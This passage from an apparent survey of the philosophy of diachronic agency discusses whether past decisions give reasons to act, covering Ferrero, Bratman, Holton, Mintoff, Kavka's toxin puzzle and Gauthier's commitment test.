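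Verbeek takes his idea of authority from Raz's service conception, on which authorities earn obedience by helping people act on reasons they already have. An authority can do this by knowing more than the people it guides, or by choosing one of several acceptable arrangements for everyone to follow, such as driving on the left. Verbeek calls the first kind of authority epistemic and the second coordinating.

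A sales call can illustrate epistemic authority over oneself. Suppose you compared phone contracts on Sunday and decided to keep yours. On Tuesday a salesman calls with an offer that expires that night. You are serving dinner and cannot check his figures, and he has had far more practice at sales calls than you have. It is sensible to let Sunday's decision stand because you were better placed to judge then. Ferrero's theory supports the same conclusion, as does the view that Sunday's decision is good evidence about the contracts.

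Authority that comes from coordinating people is harder to have over oneself. Drivers need a common rule because each has to fit in with the others, but someone choosing between equally good holidays usually has nobody to fit in with. The comparison with parliament is also weak for mistaken decisions. If parliament miscalculates a tax rate, citizens may still have to pay it until parliament changes the law, because they cannot change it themselves. The traveller who miscalculated about Paris made the decision herself, so she can reverse it as soon as she notices the mistake.

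Ferrero rejects the comparison with commands for a related reason. A ruler's command may bind subjects who would never have reached the same decision, however well they deliberated, but a decision would have no authority over the traveller if she could not expect to reach it again. Ferrero notes that Raz allowed evidence of this kind to support deferring to a decision, but grouped it with other grounds, such as the need to coordinate or to end deliberation.

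In *Trust and Diachronic Agency* (2003), which Ferrero discusses, Hinchman argues that a person's decision gives her a reason that pre-empts others because she trusts the earlier self who made it, provided that self was trustworthy. Predicting that she would still agree with the decision is not enough, in his view. A gambler who always overestimates his chances may be quite sure that he would place the same bet again, but that doesn't give him a reason to rely on his decision to place it.

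Ferrero agrees with this criticism and tries to meet it with two of his conditions: the earlier self must not have been irrational, and the agreement must hold in the absence of the person's present defects. He thinks trust explains why someone does not weigh the merits again, but not what makes her earlier self worth trusting. Hinchman could answer that people often rely on a friend's word without first gathering evidence that the friend is reliable. But if the walker reaches the fork and begins to doubt her decision, she will probably ask herself whether she was thinking clearly in the hut and whether anything has changed, which are the questions Ferrero's conditions address.

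Heeney (2019), in *Diachronic agency and practical entitlement*, argues that a decision preserves a favourable standing that the person's deliberation has already earned, without itself providing a reason to act. Someone who rationally decides to do something is entitled to do it when the time comes and needs no new reason to justify it. Memory seems to work similarly for belief. A mathematician who proved a theorem last year can rely on it today without going through the proof again, but remembering the theorem does not add a step to the proof.

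Heeney's view fits the bootstrapping objection well, because preserving an entitlement to act does not strengthen the case for acting. If the traveller's deliberation did not entitle her to go, her decision has no entitlement to preserve. If she can be entitled despite an honest miscalculation, she is entitled only in the sense that she can act on her decision without being irrational, and it may still be true that she ought to stay at home.

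### Whether autonomy over time is a special problem

At breakfast you decide to have an avocado burrito for lunch, and at noon you walk to the restaurant and order it. Nefsky and Tenenbaum, in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, use this case to introduce a problem that Ferrero and others have tried to solve. Your earlier self seems to control you if you simply carry out the morning's decision, but if you act only on what you judge best at noon, you seem unable to settle anything in advance. Velleman concludes that a decision must give one's later self a reason to carry it out. He knows that many people think it foolish to honour a commitment for its own sake, but he thinks the need to explain how people govern themselves over time is decisive. He hopes to base such reasons on his view that autonomy is the built-in goal of action.

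Nefsky and Tenenbaum object that this is the wrong reason. You chose the burrito because it would be delicious, but on Velleman's view you now eat it at least partly to preserve your autonomy, and on Paul's view, partly to preserve your confidence in your own decisions. Velleman could reply that the new reason matters only if you reconsider. But that reason would still be what made your action autonomous, and being given a new reason does not always leave you free, as when a robber gives you an excellent reason to hand over your wallet by threatening your life.

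They raise a similar objection to using Bratman's 2012 principle about keeping to intentions as a solution, though Bratman argues for the principle differently. Rational requirements can also be used to manipulate people. A neighbour who knows that you intend to clean your house thoroughly could scatter his dirty laundry on your floor and block the doors so that you cannot throw it out. Coherence would then require you to wash his clothes or give up your plan. Against Bratman's own argument, they deny that changing one's mind between equal options breaks up a person's point of view. A customer who keeps switching between a red shirt and a blue one is indecisive, but she acts throughout on the same view, that the shirts are equally good.

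Their own solution is that you act autonomously at noon because you are carrying out an intention you freely formed yourself at breakfast. They think the supposed problem relies on two incompatible assumptions. Forming an intention and later acting on it requires the same agent at both times, but the decision looks like an order from outside only if somebody else made it.

They also don't think the gap in time makes an important difference. You might change your mind before lunch, but someone who decides to bake a cake right now might also have decided otherwise after another minute's thought. People can manipulate their present selves as well as their future ones. A host who is eating leftovers from his guests' plates can pour detergent on the food to stop himself, even as his other hand lifts the fork. Every action also takes time, so someone walking to the library relies on the same intention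 from one street to the next, usually without deliberating again.

Ferrero's theory avoids the charge of coercion, because the pressure to follow a decision comes only from recognising that your earlier deliberation was at least as good as any you could manage now. Nefsky and Tenenbaum object that this makes acting on a decision too much like taking expert advice. Suppose you decide at breakfast to have a burrito for lunch. You are probably better placed at noon to judge what you would enjoy, and you may know that you often change your mind about food. Ferrero's conditions then fail, yet you act autonomously if you simply order the burrito. It would also be fine to reconsider on the way, and doing so need not waste your mental resources, since you might otherwise spend the walk humming a song.

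Ferrero has a partial reply. He offers his conditions as a standard for decisions rather than a description of everything people do, and he accepts that habits and other mechanisms can replace judgement where people do not mind. Ordering lunch may be such a case, though signing a contract is not. But if you can order lunch autonomously without meeting the conditions, they do not explain what makes acting on a past decision autonomous. They are more convincing as an account of when it is wise to rely on a past decision.

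Nefsky and Tenenbaum accept something close to the picture that Ferrero criticised in Broome. They think an intention can simply persist and move a person to act without any loss of self-government. This removes one argument for thinking that decisions create reasons, though they do not claim to have ruled out every other. It also leaves open when a person should reconsider. The walker who hears about the bridge can autonomously keep to the valley path, but she would be foolish to do so.

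They allow that a past decision can occasionally work like expert advice. In their example, someone watching a Tai Chi group in a park decides to take classes, and then a stray baseball knocks her unconscious. She wakes up without the intention. Later she remembers deciding to sign up, but not why. If she signs up only because of that memory, she is not carrying out a current intention. Whether she should sign up depends on how well she was thinking in the park, and a friend who knew as much about that as she does would have the same evidence that the classes are a good idea.

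## Keeping a plan against a later judgement

Deferring to an earlier decision makes sense when fresh deliberation would agree with it, but it is harder to see why anyone should keep to a plan she no longer thinks best. A driver may have learned that another road is faster than the one she chose. A diner who resolved to have one glass of wine may want a second when the bottle is in front of her, although she has learned nothing new. And someone may have received the whole benefit of a plan when she adopted it, so that carrying it out would now only make her worse off.

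### New information

In *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, Mintoff (2002) describes a driver who is going to San Francisco and can take Route 101 or Route 280. She has equal reason to take either, and she picks the 101. Before she acts on that decision, she hears that a new section of the 280 has opened, which makes that route slightly more convenient. She would have chosen the 280 if she had known, and she loses nothing by changing her mind. Mintoff thinks she should switch to the 280.

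If her intention added 2 to the merits of the 101 and the news added only 1 to those of the 280, she ought to ignore the news, just as the tie-breaker view implied that you should turn down the free night in Melbourne. Mintoff uses the case against Howard Sobel, who suggests that people can make an intended action rational by placing extra value on steadfastness. Some people may well have such a preference, but it would make the driver keep to the 101 when nothing else favours it.

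### Weights and filters

An intention can also filter deliberation by limiting the options a person weighs, without adding weight to any of them. Bratman's plan to meet a friend worked this way when it ruled out the afternoon limousine. While the driver treats the choice of route as settled, she thinks about how to get onto the 101 and does not compare it with the 280. If the news leads her to reconsider that choice, she compares the routes on their merits and takes the 280.

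A filter can still leave her on the worse road. She might ignore the news because small improvements are seldom worth her attention. She would then have more reason to take the 280, but it would be reasonable for her not to look into it. If her intention instead counted as a weight of 2 in favour of the 101, she ought to take the 101.

A decision that could never be reconsidered would be dangerous. Sobel imagines someone who can make irrevocable decisions. When she decides not to answer the door, it is like handcuffing herself to the stove, but in her head. Mintoff replies that this would not be an intention, because she could not reconsider it even if she realised she had made a big mistake. He also considers an idea suggested by Scott Shapiro's work on rules, that an intention might stop a person from thinking about the reasons against it. People can repress reasons this way, but it damages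 their ability to deliberate. Mintoff thinks that a firm but revocable decision is usually just as useful and much less risky.

Michael Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack built a filter of the safer kind into a design for artificial agents in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988). One component proposes ways of filling in the agent's existing plans, and another proposes options in response to changes in its surroundings. A compatibility filter checks these options against the existing plans and normally passes on only the compatible ones for deliberation. An override mechanism lets an incompatible option through if it meets certain conditions, such as offering an important enough opportunity, and the agent then weighs it against the plan it conflicts with. The agent wastes time reconsidering if the override is too sensitive, and misses changes that matter if it is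 not sensitive enough. Even a well-designed agent will sometimes pass over an option it would have chosen after deliberating.

### Temptation

*Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman 2005) describes a diner whose judgement shifts during dinner although she learns nothing new. She likes wine with dinner, but a second glass undermines her work afterwards. Thinking about her dinners in general, she prefers one glass to two, so she adopts a policy of having one. She also knows that in the middle of dinner she will often briefly think two glasses would be better just this once. Bratman asks whether she can rationally adopt the policy and then rationally follow it when she is tempted.

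In *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) sets out the difficulty using two principles. The linking principle is that a person should not form an intention if she believes she should rationally revise it when the time comes. The standard view is that what the diner should do at dinner depends on how she ranks her options then. If both are true, she cannot rationally adopt her policy, because she expects to rank the second glass higher at dinner. She could reject the standard view and let her earlier ranking settle the matter, but then she would be rather like a machine locked into a plan. In a passage that Nefsky and Tenenbaum quote, Bratman says that following through with a plan differs from following through with a tennis swing because the planner normally keeps rational control over what she does.

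Holton's own solution is for the diner not to reopen the question. He accepts that temptation often changes people's beliefs as well as their desires, and that these changes are not always irrational. With the wine in front of her, the diner might sincerely conclude that one evening's work matters very little. But Holton thinks it can be rational for her not to reconsider either what she will do or what it would be best to do. If she does not reconsider, she never reaches that conclusion, so she does not act against her judgement when she refuses the glass.

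In *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, Hinchman (2017) agrees that it can be rational to follow through on an intention you would drop if you deliberated again, but criticises Holton's account of why. Hinchman holds that committing to a course of action involves expecting your later self to be "swept along" by a narrative understanding of yourself.

In Holton's solution, a resolution works by keeping the agent from reconsidering. The solution does not help a diner who has already reconsidered and decided that a second glass would be better. Refusing it would now go against her judgement, and Holton's account gives her resolution no weight against that judgement.

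Bratman tries to help this diner too. He allows a presumption in favour of her policy, as long as she does not distrust the way she formed it. He does not also add the policy's weight to the case for refusing, because people normally base their intentions on their evaluations, and counting both would be double counting. The presumption only places a burden of proof on the case for the second glass, and a present preference for a specific alternative normally meets that burden. Keeping the policy even then would be "policy worship", which Bratman compares to what Smart calls rule worship.

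Bratman thinks the diner's case is different because of the regret she expects to feel. She knows she will be glad later if she keeps to one glass and sorry if she does not. Holton calls this the no-regret condition. A planner normally identifies with how she will see things later, so Bratman thinks this knowledge can undermine the authority of her present ranking and leave the presumption in place. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, also appeals to regret at the end of a plan, but explains its importance through a relation of trust between earlier and later selves.

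None of this gives the policy any weight of its own. Even without a policy, if the diner knew she would regret her unfinished work in the morning, she would have much the same reason to distrust her preference. Bratman could reply that she would then have no presumption in favour of refusing the glass. But her preference would normally override that presumption, so most of the case for refusing comes from the expected regret, and ultimately from the value of the work.

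Bratman also argues that the policy represents where the diner stands better than a passing preference does, because it organises her thought and action over time. This argument concerns what is rational given a person's own attitudes, and Bratman sets aside whether those attitudes track anything worthwhile. A miser's lifelong policy of refusing beggars might represent him better than a moment of generosity does, but it would not follow that he had a reason to refuse.

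Holton doubts that the no-regret condition is necessary. Yuri loves both Tonia and Lara. He vows undying commitment to whichever of them he is with, and his life is arranged so that he keeps seeing both. Everyone involved can see that he should choose one and stick with her, because the switching is destroying their trust in him. But if Yuri is naturally contented, he will not regret his choice whichever woman he ends up with, and if he is naturally discontented, he will regret it either way. The condition fails in both cases. Yuri's reason to stop switching seems to be the harm it does, and he would have that reason whichever woman he had most recently chosen.

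Treating a change of mind as temptation also assumes that it will pass. The diner expects to return to her usual view by bedtime, but a student who planned a career in law may find ten years later that she no longer cares about it. Morton (2013), in *Deliberating for Our Far Future Selves*, argues that a person has authority to deliberate for her distant future self only if the two share a normative perspective. She must be confident that her future self will appreciate the force of her reasons as she does now. If the student has lost that perspective for good, choosing a different career is not giving in to temptation.

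### The toxin puzzle

Some plans bring their benefit as soon as a person adopts them. In the best-known example, from *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983), a billionaire offers you a million dollars for intending to drink a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You must intend at midnight tonight to drink it tomorrow afternoon, and a brain scanner will detect whether you have that intention. If you do, the money will be in your account tomorrow morning, hours before the time for drinking, and you may then change your mind without losing the money.

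The offer looks like an easy way to get rich, because you never have to drink the toxin. But if you plan to change your mind after midnight, you do not intend to drink it. The contract forbids giving yourself a new incentive to drink, such as hiring someone to kill you if you don't. It also forbids hypnosis and arranging to forget the relevant facts. You are the first person to receive the offer, so you have no evidence that only people who drink the toxin win the money. As midnight approaches, you strain to form the intention and tell yourself that you will drink it.

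Ken Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out Kavka's reasoning as an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. By tomorrow afternoon you will already have won the money or failed to win it, whatever you do then.
2. So you will have no good reason to drink the toxin, and the pain will be a substantial reason not to.
3. You know this tonight.
4. You cannot intend to do something if you rightly believe that you will have no good reason to do it and a substantial reason not to.
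5. So you cannot form the intention tonight, and you cannot win the money.

Kavka thinks that reasons for acting constrain intentions much as evidence constrains beliefs. A large prize for believing something does not enable you to believe it without evidence. Similarly, you have a strong reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide, though not universal, agreement that ordinary rational people could not form the intention just by deciding to.

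Anyone who thinks that intentions are reasons might try to reject the second step of this argument, since intending to drink the toxin would give you a reason to drink it. But Levy points out that this reason would have to outweigh a day of pain, and a bare decision is unlikely to provide one that strong. Anticipated regret does not help either, because if you already have the money, you will not regret leaving the toxin alone, and drinking it would only make you ill.

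### Mowing the lawn

Mintoff gives a less contrived example. A man who is about to go away offers you thirty dollars now to mow his lawn for the next ten weeks. You are not friends, and you may never need to meet again. Before you agree, you have no reason to mow his lawn. Yet it seems you could sincerely agree, take the money and then mow, and we would not usually call you irrational. Mintoff concludes that intentions can make actions rational, and asks how.

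He argues that your intention does not do this by providing evidence that mowing is a good idea. When you accepted the offer, you knew your reasons favoured not mowing, because of the effort, and you learn nothing new about them by deciding to mow. Preparing for the job does not help either. A hotel booking can make a holiday more attractive, but driving to the man's house and unloading the mower does not make mowing his lawn more attractive.

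The other possibility he describes is that a commitment can justify an action directly. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) defends a view of this kind. It begins with two farmers who would each do better if they harvested together. One farmer's crops are ready next week and the other's a week later. The first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, he will gain nothing by helping in return. If he always does what will be best for him from then on, he cannot sincerely assure his neighbour that he will help. The neighbour knows this, so they both harvest alone.

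### Gauthier's test

Gauthier proposes that when the time comes to act, a person in this position should compare how well her life will go if she carries out her commitment with how well it would have gone if she had made no such commitment. If carrying it out leaves her at least as well off, she should choose only among actions compatible with the commitment. Otherwise, the commitment has proved foolish, and she should do whatever is now best.

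Suppose that a day's illness is as bad for you as losing $5,000, and that ten weeks of mowing is as bad as losing $20. In the last row of the table, the grass grows so fast that the mowing is as bad as losing $40.

| Commitment | Carrying it out | Never having made it | Taking the money and doing nothing | What the test favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking the toxin | $995,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | drinking |
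| Mowing, at a cost of $20 | $10 | $0 | $30 | mowing |
| Mowing, at a cost of $40 | −$10 | $0 | $30 | doing nothing |

Gauthier compares keeping a commitment with having made none, rather than with having made the best one available. If you offer $100 for something the seller would have let go for $50, you have made a poor offer. But if the thing is worth $100 to you, Gauthier thinks you should still pay. A seller would be foolish to deal with you if they expected you to go back on any offer you later thought too generous.

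Unlike the view that every intention adds some weight, Gauthier's test gives the right result in the Paris case. Let *b* be the benefit that a person got from adopting a plan, and let *k* be what carrying it out will cost her compared with the best alternative. If the plan has had no other effects, carrying it out leaves her with *b* − *k* more than she would have had without it. The test therefore tells her to carry it out only if

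*b* ≥ *k*.

The traveller who miscalculated gained nothing from deciding, so *b* is 0. The trip is worse than staying at home by 1, so *k* is 1, and she should stay at home. In general, the test supports choosing a worse option over a better one only if adopting the plan brings a benefit of its own, as in the toxin case, where *b* is a million dollars.

### A benefit already secured

The obvious objection is that by the afternoon you have the million dollars whatever you do, so the money gives you no reason to drink the toxin. Drinking leaves you with *b* − *k*, and not drinking leaves you with *b*. Never having made the commitment is no longer an option, so it is hard to see why you should compare drinking with that.

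Gauthier replies by imagining that, before midnight, you could have yourself tied to a couch for the night, with a tube in your mouth that would release the toxin in the morning, and that the billionaire would accept this as proof of your intention. A million dollars would be worth a miserable night and a day of illness. But Gauthier says it would surely be better just to make up your mind to drink the toxin and avoid the miserable night. His critics agree that this would be better if you could do it, but they still think that drinking would be irrational. Gauthier answers that they then have to recommend outwitting one's own rationality. He thinks we should judge ways of deliberating by all their effects, including the commitments they make possible, and he calls it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

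It may well be beneficial to be that sort of person. But in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) argues that a disposition can be worth having and acquiring even though it is irrational to act on it. He imagines being on a desert island with someone who tries to enslave him by threatening to explode a bomb. Each can tell what the other intends, so Parfit makes himself disposed to ignore threats, and this once saves his life. Later, in a momentary lapse, the other person threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. Rescuers have just landed on the beach, so he will soon be free if he gives in.

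Without the disposition, Parfit would have died some time ago, so he has gained from it even if it kills him now. His target is an earlier version of Gauthier's view, which implied that he should keep the coconut and die. The 1994 test involves a similar comparison and seems to give the same result. Gauthier allows people to change their minds when their situation differs significantly from what they had reasonably expected, and he might say that this threat counts. But that would not help with the toxin, since nothing unexpected happens between midnight and the afternoon.

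Gauthier's commitments work partly as filters. He thinks that you cannot sincerely commit yourself to drinking the toxin while intending to consider not drinking it. In Bratman, Israel and Pollack's design, a filter is worth having because it saves time and thought. That reason hardly applies to the toxin, because the next afternoon you need almost no time or thought to see that you would be better off not drinking it.

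Gauthier's theory also leaves some useful commitments impossible. In one of his examples, he would get 5 from harvesting alone. If he and his neighbour help each other, he has an 80 per cent chance of getting 8 and a 20 per cent chance of getting 0, and he will find out which only after his neighbour has helped him. He would get 6.4 on average, so it seems worth assuring his neighbour that he will return the help. But if he is unlucky, keeping that assurance will leave him with 0 when he would otherwise have had 5, so under his test he need not keep it. The neighbour would get 9 from working alone, 10 from helping if Gauthier returned the help, and 0 if he did not. Knowing that Gauthier will return it only if he is lucky, the neighbour expects an average of 8 from helping and so works alone.

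Gauthier tries to handle such cases by applying the test to general policies, whose gains on some occasions can make up for losses on others. But he concedes that no account of reasons can guarantee that people who follow it will do best as judged from every point in time. He objected that on his critics' view, being rational can stop people from making commitments that would benefit them, but this also happens on his own view, though less often.

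The lawn agreement seems more convincing than the toxin case, probably because the man who paid you has a claim on you. Gauthier speaks of assurances instead of promises because he wants to set such moral considerations aside. To do the same here, suppose the man has a brain scanner and pays thirty dollars to anyone who intends to mow his lawn, but does not care whether anybody mows it. The figures in the table stay the same, yet once you have the money, ten weeks of mowing seems pointless. Mintoff quotes a milder case from Sobel, who will give you a nickel now if you intend to hand him a red pencil in five minutes, but does not mind whether you then do it. Most people could probably get the nickel, but handing over a pencil is so little trouble that they might do it anyway.
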